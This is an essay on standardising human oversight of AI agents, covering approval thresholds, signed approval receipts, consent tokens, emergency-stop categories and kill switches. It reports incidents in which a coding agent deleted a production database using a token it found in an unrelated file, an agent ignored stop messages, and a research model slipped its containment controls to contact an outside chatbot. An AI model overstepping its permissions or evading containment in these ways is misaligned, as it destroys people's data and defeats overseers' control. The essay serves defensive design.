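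*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks might not work for agents, which can act faster than people, spawn subagents, and take actions that may be impossible to undo. It adds that oversight can be expensive enough to defeat the purpose of an autonomous agent. A standard can't solve the problem of irreversible actions, which a person has to catch beforehand. But the difficulty with subagents is a reason for agents to respond to a stop in a common way, since a stop that each vendor handles differently is most likely to fail when many agents are involved.

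### Thresholds: when an agent must ask

With a common threshold, the employee would know the most that any vendor's agent could pay without asking. But €1,000 is a routine purchase for a building firm and a large one for most households, so no single figure suits both.

Categories of situations that need human approval are easier to standardise than numerical thresholds. Singapore's framework for agents, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, lists four: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and boundaries set by the user. But the last two differ from user to user by definition, and even "irreversible" needs interpretation, because a bank may be able to recall a transfer for an hour but not afterwards.

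Setting the threshold low to be safe would also do harm. Both Anthropic and Perplexity told NIST that approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts start to approve them without reading, is a core vulnerability. If 20 agents each ask one supervisor a question every ten minutes, the supervisor gets a question every 30 seconds on average. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, concludes that the evidence does not establish the correct threshold, especially for people who supervise many agents at once. It also warns that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level input. Even a well-timed question therefore needs to include details such as the account number.

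A fixed figure would also conflict with the practice Bengio and colleagues favour of requiring fewer approvals as an agent proves reliable.

Thresholds can be portable without being the same for every firm. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose to standardise the description of a whole application: its agents, tools and data sources, what each may do, and the checkpoints where work pauses for a person. The description would not depend on any particular agent, tool protocol or framework. A firm could write once that payments above €1,000 go to a checkpoint, and any conforming system that runs the application would enforce that rule. Luo and Leon-Garcia's prototype demonstrates some parts of the proposal.

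Their proposal suits the threshold problem better than a longer list of messages would, because the firm chooses the figure and only the notation is common. It works less well for an agent that runs on another company's servers. The firm's system could hold the request to B's agent until someone approves it, but could not monitor or hold what B's agent does next.

### Screens: what people have to learn

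An employee with six consoles has to remember six ways to stop an agent, and may need one of them in a hurry. With a common control, they would only have to learn one. This is the strongest argument for standardising anything on the screen, and it applies most to the controls people use least, because people don't learn those through daily use.

The case for a common standard does not extend to the whole screen, since a coding agent and a payments agent have to show different things. Vendors also compete on supervision design, and that competition has produced some results. Anthropic developed Plan Mode because users were not paying attention to repeated prompts. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's Operator agent has a "watch mode" that requires the user to supervise actively while the agent is on sensitive sites such as email. If someone had standardised the screen when agents were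 new, they would probably have chosen a box asking the user to approve each action, the design whose weakness both companies were trying to overcome.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends judging oversight by whether people detect problems, how well and how quickly they intervene, how much mental effort it takes, and whether they recover the situation. Such results would give a standards committee a reason to prefer one layout over another. Until then, the committee could still require that a stop control always be within reach and that work can resume after "pause" but not after "stop".

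### Whether to standardise now or wait

What people learn is also hard to change. The economic historian Paul David made this argument about the typewriter keyboard in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Typists trained on the QWERTY layout because employers had QWERTY machines, and employers bought QWERTY machines because typists knew them. Hardly anyone switched to the rival Dvorak layout, even though retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days of full-time work in US Navy experiments that David cited.

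Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the Navy study was badly designed and that August Dvorak, who had a financial interest in the layout, was probably involved in it. They preferred a 1956 study for the US General Services Administration, which found no advantage in retraining typists. They argued that QWERTY survived because no alternative was better enough to justify switching. The exchange is a reason not to assume that every old standard is bad, but it is less reassuring about override, because a poor override design can stay hidden until an emergency.

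Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner's *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) explains when an industry gets stuck with an old standard. In its model, firms that all prefer a new standard, and all know it, will switch. If each firm is unsure what the others want, they may all keep the old standard even though all would gain by switching together. The paper calls this excess inertia. A vendor that supported a better stop message before any console did would bear the cost and get no benefit, so it would have reason to wait.

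Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about where to send internet traffic, but the protocol has no built-in way to verify that information. Chan and colleagues recount that in 2008, a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube in Pakistan accidentally sent out routing information that brought the site down worldwide. A verifiable version of BGP exists, but networks have been slow to adopt it. An approval message that nobody can verify could spread in the same way, which is a reason to build verification into the first version.

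An early standard can also fail to catch on. Luo and Leon-Garcia mention the agent communication standards of the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, which defined structured messages for agents well before language models. Those standards now serve as conceptual precedents, and the developers of MCP and A2A wrote new protocols.

Having to redo the work later is a weak reason to wait, at least for the message format. If the company with 6 consoles and 20 agents built its 26 adaptors and then rebuilt them all three times, it would have written 104, still fewer than the 120 it would need without a standard. Getting everyone to change at the same time is harder. MCP's six-monthly releases already give vendors shared dates for making changes, and any override standard could use the same schedule.

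The case for waiting is much stronger for rules about whole chains of agents, because a committee that set detailed ones today would be guessing. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) finds no validated method for determining whether oversight stays in proportion to risk along a chain when no person sees the intermediate results. The paper accepts that a standard must eventually settle this, but says the evidence to do so does not yet exist. An international guide to human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, was at the draft ballot stage in November 2025. It is advisory and does not treat a group of cooperating agents as one system.

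But delay narrows the options, because vendors keep building. GovAI's *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* expects agent developers to create better ways for agents to communicate, because doing so is in the developers' own interest. Chan and colleagues are less sure that the market will supply enough oversight. They compare AI companies to social media companies, which have not offered users finer control over sensational content that brings in advertising money. An AI company could likewise hesitate to let users restrict purchases that earn it a share of the sale.

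Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro's *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985) gives a reason to expect the largest vendors in particular to resist a common override format. It analyses products that become more valuable as more people use compatible ones, and finds that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility even when it would benefit society, while firms with small networks tend to favour it. OpenAI and Google's quick adoption of MCP seems to contradict this, but MCP gave their products access to thousands of services. A common override format would make it easier for customers to switch to a rival, because they could supervise the rival's agents from the console they already have. A dominant vendor has more to lose from that, and its objections will carry more weight once most companies supervise their agents through its console.

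## Specifying consent and approval

A standard approval message is useful only if a yes authorises what the person thinks it does, and if the action cannot go ahead without that approval. Many agents, including OpenClaw, fail the second condition because their only safeguard against a destructive action is a written instruction to the model.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation software for car rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It looked for an access token, a string that software presents in place of a password,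 and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web domains, but Railway, the company's hosting provider, accepted it for deletions too. The deletion took nine seconds and appeared to erase the backups as well.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted a rule against destructive or irreversible git commands (git is a tool for tracking versions of code) and wrote that it had broken that rule. The rule did not literally cover a request to a hosting provider, so the agent would have had to extend it to that case. Crane concluded that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing", and that enforcement belongs in the services that carry out the action.

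Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees that the company's programming interface deleted the volume at once on any authenticated request, while customers who deleted a volume in the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, but Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed, though the setup screen did not make the choice obvious. Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway later recovered the data. Railway now also delays deletions through the programming interface by 48 hours.

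Where an undo period is possible, it probably protects better than approval, because nobody has to spot the mistake in advance. It helps less with a bank transfer, which may be impossible to recall. For such cases, Crane wants a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name or answering an email. But an agent can type a name, and it can answer the email if it has access to the inbox. Kumaresan states the requirement more precisely, saying that an agent may propose an action in full detail but must not be able to authorise it.

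### Four failures to rule out

HARP, the Human Authorization & Review Protocol, is a proposal for approving the actions of coding agents. It lists the failures that such a protocol has to prevent. In a substitution, the person approves one action and the software executes another, such as the same payment to a different account. In a replay, the software reuses an old approval for a new payment. The screen may also misstate the action, so that the person agrees to something they have not seen. And the software may skip the approval step.

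PocketOS suffered this last kind of bypass. Cursor advertised protections against destructive commands, but Railway's server did not require proof that anyone had approved the deletion, so nothing else stopped a command that got past Cursor.

### Binding an approval to the invoice

Binding ties an approval to the exact action shown. Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, an Internet-Draft from a company that develops such a protocol, uses a wire transfer of $2.4 million as its example. Slightly simplified, the same method works like this for the €4,800 invoice:

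1. The bank's server writes a record of the proposed payment. It contains the action, the payee, the account number, the amount, the invoice number, a long random number that the server will never use again, and an expiry time 15 minutes ahead.
2. The server puts the record into a fixed form, with the fields in a set order and no stray spaces. The standard also has to settle details such as whether the amount is "4800" or "4800.00", because the next step treats them as different.
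3. The server computes a digest, *d* = SHA-256(record). Changing a single character of the record produces an unrelated digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second record with the same one.
4. The employee's phone displays the payment from that record and computes the digest itself. If the employee agrees and confirms with a fingerprint or PIN, the phone signs *d* with a private key that never leaves the device. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the phone can produce it.
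5. Just before paying, the bank's server rebuilds the record from the instruction it is about to execute and computes a new digest, *d′*. It checks the employee's signature against *d′*, and also checks that the approval has not expired and that the random number is unused. If everything is in order, it marks the number as used and pays.

Suppose a fraudster who controls B's agent waits for the employee to sign, then replaces the supplier's account, ending in 0417, with one ending in 9930. The bank rebuilds the record with 9930, so *d′* differs from *d* and the signature does not match. Sending the old digest with the altered payment doesn't help, because the bank relies only on the digest it computes itself.

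| What goes wrong | What the bank's check finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes the account number after the approval | The signature does not match the new digest | No payment |
| B's agent presents the approval a second time | The random number is already used | No second payment |
| The approval arrives after 20 minutes | The expiry time has passed | No payment |
| A payment call arrives without an approval | There is no signature | No payment |
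| The invoice itself carried a fraudster's account number, and the employee approved it | Everything matches | The bank pays the fraudster |

In this design, the two vendors' agents only relay the approval. The bank can still see what the employee agreed to after the approval passes through A2A, AG-UI and MCP, even if one of the agents is faulty or hostile.

That holds only if the bank itself checks the approval. Schrock considers verification by the system that executes the action the strongest arrangement. A check in a layer between the agent and that system is weaker, because whoever controls the layer's code can bypass it. If B's software verified approvals but the bank still accepted any call with B's token, a stolen token would be enough to make a payment, much as one was enough to delete the PocketOS database.

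### Dynamic linking in EU payments

European banks already do something similar. Since September 2019, the European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2018/389 has required "dynamic linking" for most online payments. The bank must tell the payer the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. The code becomes invalid if either changes, and the bank may accept it only once. This is why a banking app shows the payee and amount before it asks for a fingerprint.

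Dynamic linking is good evidence that binding can work for ordinary people on ordinary phones. However, it ties the code only to the amount and payee, not to an invoice or the agent that proposed the payment. The regulation also has exemptions, including one for payees on the payer's trusted list and one for certain corporate payment systems, so the bank might not have to apply dynamic linking to the firm's transfer. A standard for agents could extend the principle beyond payments. For a deletion, it would tie the approval to the identity of the volume and whether it holds production data.

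### What the approver sees

Schrock considers a misleading display the gravest risk in the protocol. A signature proves that somebody agreed to what was on the screen, but not that the screen was accurate. The draft therefore requires the phone to build its display from the exact data it signs, never from a separate description. For high-value actions, the policy must also fix the screen layout in advance. Above a threshold the organisation sets, a second channel, independent of the approval service, must repeat details such as the amount and the payee.

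An approval screen can reproduce a command exactly and still not help people understand what they are approving. Such a screen at PocketOS would have shown a web address and a volume identifier beginning with `3d2c42fb`, but not the words "production database". The service that executes the action often has to supply that meaning. In the flight-booking example that Rosenberg and colleagues give for CHEQ, the airline adds a description to the flight number, identifying it as the overnight flight from Newark to Madrid. The airline's signature covers both, so the record shows who supplied the description if it turns out to be wrong.

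The agent's own reasons need more caution. Schrock allows the agent a statement of up to 280 characters, which the phone must show as plain text and label as an unverified claim. Without the label, a person might believe a manipulated agent that writes "finance has already checked this" next to the approve button.

### CHEQ, HEM and HARP

None of the three main proposals is a standard. CHEQ and HEM are individual Internet-Drafts, not the work of an IETF group. A draft normally becomes an IETF standard only after a working group adopts it, participants reach rough consensus, and the IETF's steering group approves it for publication. Sato lists HEM's intended status as "Standards Track", but that is the author's goal and does not imply a decision by the IETF.

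| | CHEQ | HEM | HARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Individual Internet-Draft, expired in April 2026 | Individual Internet-Draft, version 07 of September 2026 | Draft specifications on the project's own website |
| What holds the action back | The service that would execute it | A controller outside the agent | A local enforcer that intercepts the agent's actions |
| Possible answers | Accept or reject | Six decisions, with a plain refusal only in some cases | Allow or deny |
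| Who signs the answer | A confirmation server, after the person logs in | The person, over the request's number but not its contents | The person's phone, over the digest of the action |
| What happens on silence | No rule yet | The request goes to the next person, and automatic approval is possible in some cases | The request expires and the action does not run |

CHEQ prevents the model from making or altering the user's decision. When an agent calls a service that requires confirmation, the service replies with three web addresses. The user confirms at one, the confirmation server fetches the details from another, and the agent checks the third for the result. The confirmation page can also collect details the model should not see, as in MCP's URL mode. However, the sections for the detailed specification contain only the words "to be filled in". The draft requires protection against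 replay, but its sample confirmation has neither a one-time number nor an expiry time.

CHEQ also relies on the service to recognise that an agent is calling, for example from its account or network address. The PocketOS agent used a token that the company had made for its own command-line work, so it would have looked like a member of staff. A service would do better to base approval requirements on the action, regardless of who seems to be calling. That would disrupt automated scripts, which Abdelwahab says rely on immediate execution, so scripts would need a standing permission limited to their job.

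HEM gives people more choice, letting them approve, approve with constraints, redirect the agent to a different action, end the session, defer the decision, or approve extra resources for a task that is running out of them. They can simply refuse only when the controller asks for clarification or confirmation before an action, and Sato notes that even this is not settled. In other cases, a person who wants to say no has to name an alternative or end the session. The controller rejects an order to end the session unless it includes a written safety reason, while an ordinary approval needs no reason. Refusing should take no more effort than approving, so this part of the draft needs to change.

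The signature in HEM is also weaker than the one in the worked example. It covers the request's number, the employee's identity, the decision and the time. To learn what the employee approved, the bank must also check the controller's signature on the request with that number, as version 06 of the draft made explicit. A compromised controller could sign two different requests with the same number and pair the employee's approval with either. Adding the digest of the action to what the employee signs would prevent this.

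HEM is still rough in other ways. According to Sato's notes, version 05 had lost the text defining the six decisions and the time limits, and version 06 restored it. HARP comes closest to the worked example, with a digest, a one-time number, an expiry time and a signature from the person's phone. Its weakness is that it assumes nothing can execute without passing through the local enforcer, and the PocketOS agent shows that a model can be resourceful in finding another route.

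### When nobody answers

A system fails closed if it refuses an action when no valid answer arrives. HARP does this for every error, including a failed signature check or an expired approval. This trades availability for security, although HARP's developers deny it, because anyone who can block messages to the employee's phone can also block the payment. The trade is right for a bank transfer, since a late payment is easier to correct than a wrong one.

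If someone doesn't answer, HEM passes the request to the next person on a list. Each person has at least 60 seconds to answer. If nobody does, the controller suspends the work or ends the session. Together, the time limits have to fit within the approval's expiry. If the employee and then the finance manager each had ten minutes, the 15-minute approval in the worked example would expire while the manager was still deciding, and the bank would have to issue a new record for the manager.

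Sato also allows automatic approval after a timeout if the firm's policy permits the action. The draft rules this out for actions that the firm has classed as high-value or that policy specifically sends to a person, so the safeguard depends largely on how actions are classified. A common standard could instead ban approval by timeout for payments, deletions and anything else that people can't reverse. For other work, refusing can also do harm, such as when an agent is halfway through moving a database. HEM's requirement that the firm choose the outcome in advance is sensible in those cases.

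### Retries that pay twice

Suppose the bank pays the supplier but its confirmation never reaches B's client. The client cannot distinguish a lost confirmation from a failed payment, so it retries. If the bank treated the retry as a new payment, the supplier would receive €9,600.

The one-time number prevents that, but a specification should also define how the bank responds to the second call. Schrock requires the bank to reject the approval as a replay, and HEM likewise rejects a decision on a request that is no longer open. But if the bank only rejects the call, B's client can't tell whether the first payment succeeded. The bank should instead return the result of the first attempt without paying again. Many payment services already do this with an "idempotency key", a number the client attaches to every attempt at the same payment.

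The bank also has to handle a crash between marking the number as used and making the payment. If it marks the number first, the supplier gets nothing, and if it pays first, a retry pays the supplier again. It therefore has to record both changes together or, where the payment runs on a separate system, check the payment's status before acting on a retry.

The model can still propose the same payment again. The new request will have a new random number, and an employee who assumes the first attempt failed may well approve it. The bank or the firm's accounting software can use the invoice number in the record to find the earlier payment and warn the employee.

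An approval under HARP can apply once, until a set time, or for a session. A timed approval may allow repeated use if the firm's policy does. Repeated use is convenient for an agent that runs the same software tests all afternoon, but a payment approval should always be for one use.

### Approving with changes

If the employee corrects the amount to €4,300, as in the AG-UI example, the payment's digest changes, so the employee has to sign the new record and the bank has to cancel the old one. If the firm requires two approvers and the second changes the amount, the first has to sign again. This is tedious, but otherwise the bank would hold a signature for a payment the signer never saw.

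CHEQ and HARP avoid the problem by offering only yes or no, so a correction means starting again. HEM accepts corrections as constraints or as a redirection to another action, but the employee's signature covers neither. Software that relays the decision could loosen a €4,300 limit, and the signature would still be valid. The HEM draft is also unclear about what happens when a constraint expires. Under one rule, the controller evaluates a late action without the constraint, while another rule provides an error message for rejecting it. A standard should make the approval expire when its constraints do.

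### Consent: limits, duration and withdrawal

Consent leaves the choice of actions to the agent, so a digest of a single action can't define it. Consent has to be defined by limits that software can check each time the agent acts.

The usual way to grant standing permission online is OAuth, the system behind most "allow this app" screens. The user logs in to a service and agrees to a list of permissions, called scopes. The service then gives the app an access token limited to those scopes, and the app never receives the user's password. Each service defines its own scopes, which are typically short labels such as `payments:write`. This label lets an agent make payments but doesn't limit the payee or the amount. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension from 2023, adds structured fields for such details.

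Structured fields matter because ordinary wording is easy to misread. For example, the firm's limit for known suppliers is "up to €1,000 each". If "each" means each payment, the agent could split the €4,800 invoice into five payments of €960 without asking anyone. The consent therefore must limit the total as well as single payments. It also has to identify the agent and the suppliers, and the agent must not be able to add suppliers to the list.

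Broad permissions are often the easiest to create. According to Abdelwahab, the PocketOS token had Railway's widest access level, which covers everything in the account. Railway now steers agents towards its MCP server, where the user chooses which projects an agent may access and the tokens are short-lived. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool or, as the PocketOS agent did, find an old token in a file, so Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

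Short-lived tokens also let a withdrawal of consent take effect sooner. Some services look up every token when it arrives, so a withdrawal takes effect at once. Others accept self-contained tokens, which carry their own expiry time and the issuer's signature, without contacting the issuer. If such a token lasts an hour, the agent may keep paying suppliers for up to an hour after the employee withdraws consent. With five-minute tokens the delay is at most five minutes, but the agent's software has to renew its token 12 times an hour. The issuer must also cancel the refresh token that the software uses for renewals, or the agent will keep getting new tokens.

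Approvers can lose their authority too. If the employee signs at 14:02 and leaves the finance team at 14:05, a bank about to pay at 14:10 should find that the signature is genuine but the employee no longer has authority to approve the payment. Schrock warns that checking a receipt offline cannot reveal this, so the bank has to consult a current list of approvers.

### Passing permission to another agent

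The simplest way for A's agent to delegate the transfer is to share its token with B's agent. B's agent can then do everything that A's can, and the bank's log attributes its actions to A. OAuth has a better method, called token exchange, in which A's software trades its token for one that has narrower limits and can identify B's agent as the one acting.

B's agent should have only the permissions that every link in the chain allows. Suppose the firm lets A's agent pay any of 40 suppliers up to €1,000 until 31 December, and A's agent lets B's agent pay one of them up to €600 until Friday. B's agent can then pay that supplier €600 on Thursday, but it cannot pay €700 or pay anything the following week. Schrock applies the same rule to people who approve on someone else's behalf and recommends no more than two links, although the project's reference software does not yet check this.

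A firm's consent to one agent should not extend to another unless the firm explicitly allows it, because a firm that chose vendor A may know nothing about vendor B. If the firm withdraws consent from A's agent, any consent that agent passed on must end too. The token issuer therefore has to record which tokens were derived from which, or B's agent will keep working until its own token expires.

Sato has not settled whether one company's controller must respect another's decision that an action needs human review, or how it would verify that the review took place. The firm could require approval for the transfer in A's system, but B's controller might let it through without approval. Until companies agree on a rule, the bank is the safest place to require the employee's signature, because every route to the money passes through it.

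## Specifying the stop

A signature check at the bank blocks only payments that nobody approved. The employee also needs a stop for cases such as an agent emailing the wrong customers with a tool it has permission to use, or a payment that the employee approved and then regretted. Machine builders have had an international standard for stops for decades, and much of it applies to software.

### What a factory emergency stop must do

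ISO 13850 governs the emergency stop, the red button on industrial machines. It covers all such machines except those that are hand-held or hand-operated and those where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires that a single human action trigger the stop. The stop must work at all times and override every other function, without disabling protection such as fire suppression. It stays in force until someone resets it by hand, and no start command may take effect before then. The reset must not restart the machine, which someone has to do separately.

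OpenClaw did not meet the requirement that a stop work at all times, because Summer Yue's messages reached only the model, not the software that executed its commands. An agent's stop needs its own route to that software so that it works even when the model is mid-reply or has lost its instructions.

The rule on start commands may matter even more for agents than for machines, because schedules, incoming emails, automatic retries and other agents can all start an agent. If the employee stops the payments agent at 14:00 and a scheduled job restarts it at midnight, the employee has only delayed it. A stopped agent should therefore refuse all work until a person resets it. Its unused approvals should also lapse, since the employee presumably pressed the button because something looked wrong.

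ISO also requires a design in which the decision to press the stop button "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects". An employee who wonders whether stopping the agent will leave an order half placed may hesitate long enough for the agent to finish placing it. The designer therefore has to work out beforehand how the agent can stop safely.

The standard classes an emergency stop as a complementary measure, never a substitute for other safeguards. A factory can't remove a saw's guard just because the saw has an emergency stop. Similarly, a vendor can't use a stop button to justify letting an agent delete production data without approval. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds while nobody was watching, so nobody would have pressed a stop button in time.

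The concept of an emergency stop's "span of control", the part of the machinery that it stops, is also useful for agents. The span normally covers the whole machine, but it can be smaller if stopping all the linked machinery would create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. Anyone at the button must be able to tell what it covers. The employee's stop button in vendor A's client currently has no label showing its span. It should show whether it stops only the purchasing agent or vendor B's payments agent as well.

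### Three stop categories

ISO 13850 leaves the electrical details to another standard, IEC 60204-1, which defines three ways to stop. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises them. The table adds a possible equivalent for agents.

| Category | On a machine | For an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power at once, so that the machine coasts to a halt | Revoke the agent's credentials and computing at once |
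| 1 | Keep the power on until the machine has stopped under control, then cut it | Start nothing new, finish or undo the current transaction, then revoke everything |
| 2 | Stop under control and leave the power on | Pause, and keep the task's state and permissions |

According to the manual for a JVL motor, an emergency stop must also be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment. Category 2, which leaves the machine powered, does not qualify. A machine with power can move again, just as a paused agent that still has its bank token can make payments. A pause is useful to someone who only wants time to check an order, but it should have a separate control from the emergency stop.

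Category 0 is often not the safest choice for an agent. ISO gives the example of a magnetic chuck, which may need power during an emergency stop to keep holding the workpiece. Access tokens raise the same problem. If the token issuer revokes B's token the moment the employee presses stop, B's software can no longer ask the bank whether the payment went out, or cancel it. It would be better for the issuer to limit the token to checking a payment's status and cancelling it, then revoke it completely 30 seconds later.

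"Finish or undo" also needs a definition, and database research provides one. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem's *Sagas* (1987) splits a long job into a series of short transactions and gives each a compensating transaction that undoes its effect. The system guarantees that either all the transactions complete, or the ones that completed are followed by their compensations in reverse order. Suppose an agent has to reserve stock, book a carrier and then pay, and the employee stops it just before the payment. The software cancels the carrier booking and then releases the stock.

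A compensation doesn't erase what happened. The carrier may charge a cancellation fee, and an apology is the only compensation for an email. The developer has to write the compensations in advance, and ordinary software should run them, because a model that has just caused a problem is a poor choice to improvise them. Since compensations can hang, a category 1 stop for agents needs a time limit, after which it becomes a category 0 stop.

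### Where the comparison with machines fails

Someone can stop a machine by cutting its power, but an agent depends on several systems with separate power supplies. The payments agent's model may run in one company's data centre and the loop that calls it in another's, while the bank processes the payment. Cutting off the model stops the agent from proposing new actions, but a script the agent launched ten minutes ago keeps running.

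When agents delegate work, a stop has to reach every agent that received part of it, and the employee may not know which ones those are. If each agent takes up to 35 seconds to pass the stop to the next, the third agent in a chain may not receive it until 70 seconds after the first. Sending the stop to all of them at once would be faster, but A's software would need a list of every agent in the chain, and A2A doesn't show it the agents beyond B.

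The messages can also arrive in the wrong order. Suppose A's agent delegates the transfer just before the employee presses stop, but a slow connection delays the delegation. B's software receives a stop for a task it has no record of, ignores it, and accepts the task two seconds later. To prevent this, every task in a chain should carry the same identifier, and B's software should store the identifiers of stopped chains and refuse anything that arrives for those chains later.

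Queues cause similar trouble. An agent may have placed 300 emails in a mail service's outbox before anyone intervened, and the mail service will send them even if the agent is no longer running, so the stop has to reach the queue too. No stop can recall an email or a payment that has already been sent, so the most useful thing the software can do is report it.

A stop message might also get lost. A common remedy is a lease, a permission that expires after a short time unless renewed. If A's software stops renewing the lease, B's agent has to halt even if it never received the stop message. However, a network fault can then also halt agents that were doing nothing wrong.

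Anyone standing next to a machine may press its emergency stop button, but a stop sent over the internet needs some proof of who sent it. Otherwise, a competitor could repeatedly halt a firm's agents. The proof can be weaker than for an approval, because a false stop usually causes a delay, while a false approval can cause a loss. A firm could let anyone logged in to its client software stop an agent, even if only the finance team can approve the agent's payments.

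### What a delay costs

A software stop takes time to work, and the agent keeps acting until it does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives one of the few published figures for this delay, reporting that the company can stop a model's output in a research job within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

The company's method needs no cooperation from the model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the jobs in which researchers run models, including agents in training and evaluation. According to *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, a monitoring system sends Control Room the number of the job to stop. The next time that job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. The 35 seconds arise because the software caches its permission checks, so it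 relies for a while on an earlier result. The system fails closed, meaning that the software refuses every request if Control Room fails or someone tampers with it.

The number of actions that agents can take in the meantime is the action rate of each agent multiplied by the delay and the number of agents. The table uses an illustrative rate of four actions a second for each agent. This is fairly high, since an agent usually waits for its model between actions.

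| Time until the stop works | Further actions, one agent | Further actions, five agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 4 | 20 |
| 35 seconds | 140 | 700 |
| 5 minutes, the life of a short token | 1,200 | 6,000 |
| 1 hour, the life of a longer token | 14,400 | 72,000 |

The harm from additional actions depends on what they are. Another 700 searches would do little harm, but 140 emails to customers would be a serious embarrassment, and a single deletion was enough to harm PocketOS.

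The table also leaves out the time before anyone gives the order, which may be much longer. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model found a gap in the controls meant to keep it offline and sent a question to an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. An agent taking four actions a second could take 36,000 in that time. OpenAI announced Control Room seven weeks later.

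A designer who can't shorten the delay can slow the agent down. If the firm would tolerate at most ten unwanted emails after someone presses stop, and the stop takes 35 seconds to take effect, the mail tool must send no more than one email every 3.5 seconds.

Holding each action for a while before carrying it out works better. Suppose the mail tool holds every email for 60 seconds before sending it, and the outbox freezes 35 seconds after the employee presses stop. The freeze blocks every email the agent writes after the employee presses stop, as well as any it wrote in the 25 seconds before.

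Machine designers do much the same calculation with distances. Under ISO 13855, which covers the placement of safety devices, they multiply the speed at which a person approaches by the time the machine takes to stop, then add an allowance. If a person walks at 1.6 metres a second and the machine stops in half a second, the light curtain (the beam that detects people) must be at least 0.8 metres from the danger. An agent's outbox serves the same purpose as that distance. A standard for agents could call for vendors to state their longest stopping time, so that firms can set their own limits and holding times to match.

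### Knight Capital and the trading rules that followed

Algorithmic trading is the closest precedent in software, because trading programs also act faster than people do, and on systems that other companies own. On 1 August 2012 the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty update. The US Securities and Exchange Commission explained how in its October 2013 order against the firm.

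A technician had copied new code to seven of Knight's eight order-routing servers. The eighth still contained a disused function, and the new orders reactivated it because the developers had reused an old setting. The function did not detect that it had already filled the customer orders, so it kept sending more orders to the market. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades.

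Knight's staff tried to diagnose the fault while the system was still trading. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which reactivated the old function on those as well. The loss averaged about $170,000 a second over the 45 minutes, so a halt that took 35 seconds would have cost around $6 million, little more than 1% of what Knight lost. Knight needed a way to cut its connection to the market before anyone understood the problem.

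Since January 2018, the European Union has required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the venues it is connected to. It must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Its monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of the event that triggers it. A companion regulation requires trading venues to have their own kill function, so a firm whose systems have failed completely can ask the venue to cancel its orders.

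The rule requires the function but leaves the message format to the industry. Traders already had a suitable format in FIX, the common messaging protocol for securities orders. It includes a request to cancel a group of orders and a report on whether the venue did so. A law on agents could be equally brief if a shared stop message existed. Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires a stop for high-risk systems, is already that brief.

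Trading is an easier case in some respects. A firm deals with a limited number of regulated venues, all of which keep a list of its open orders. An agent may use any of thousands of services, many of which can't list what that agent has asked them to do. The trading rule also covers only unfilled orders, so it would have limited Knight's loss without reversing any trades.

### Choosing where to cut

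In *AI Kill Switches*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji divide the possible stops into "intervention levels". These range from the chips and buildings an AI system needs to the software and networks it acts through. The owner of each level is the organisation with technical control over the switch, and it may be neither the AI system's developer nor its user. Each level allows both narrow and broad actions. For example, a network operator can block one address or many, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole site.

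A stop at each level would affect the €4,800 invoice very differently. Vendor B's model probably runs on chips that also serve many other customers, so disconnecting them would interrupt their work and still leave the bank with a valid payment instruction. The model's developer could block B's access to the model, which would halt every agent that B operates. B itself can halt one agent's loop. The token issuer can withdraw one agent's permission to pay, and the bank can refuse one payment. The narrowest switches are also the most effective here, because they act most directly on the payment.

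The order reverses if nobody knows where the agent is. In CSET's example, an agent has escaped its environment without the knowledge of the company that deployed it. Stopping it may require several broad switches at once and much more coordination between their owners. Anyone who orders a stop has to find out where the incident originates, what the least disruptive intervention that will end it is, who owns that switch and how to reach them. Answering these questions during an incident takes time, and officials would face the same questions under some US proposals that would let them order such a shutdown. A shared protocol could answer some of them beforehand if every agent's public description listed where to send a stop and who was responsible for acting on it.

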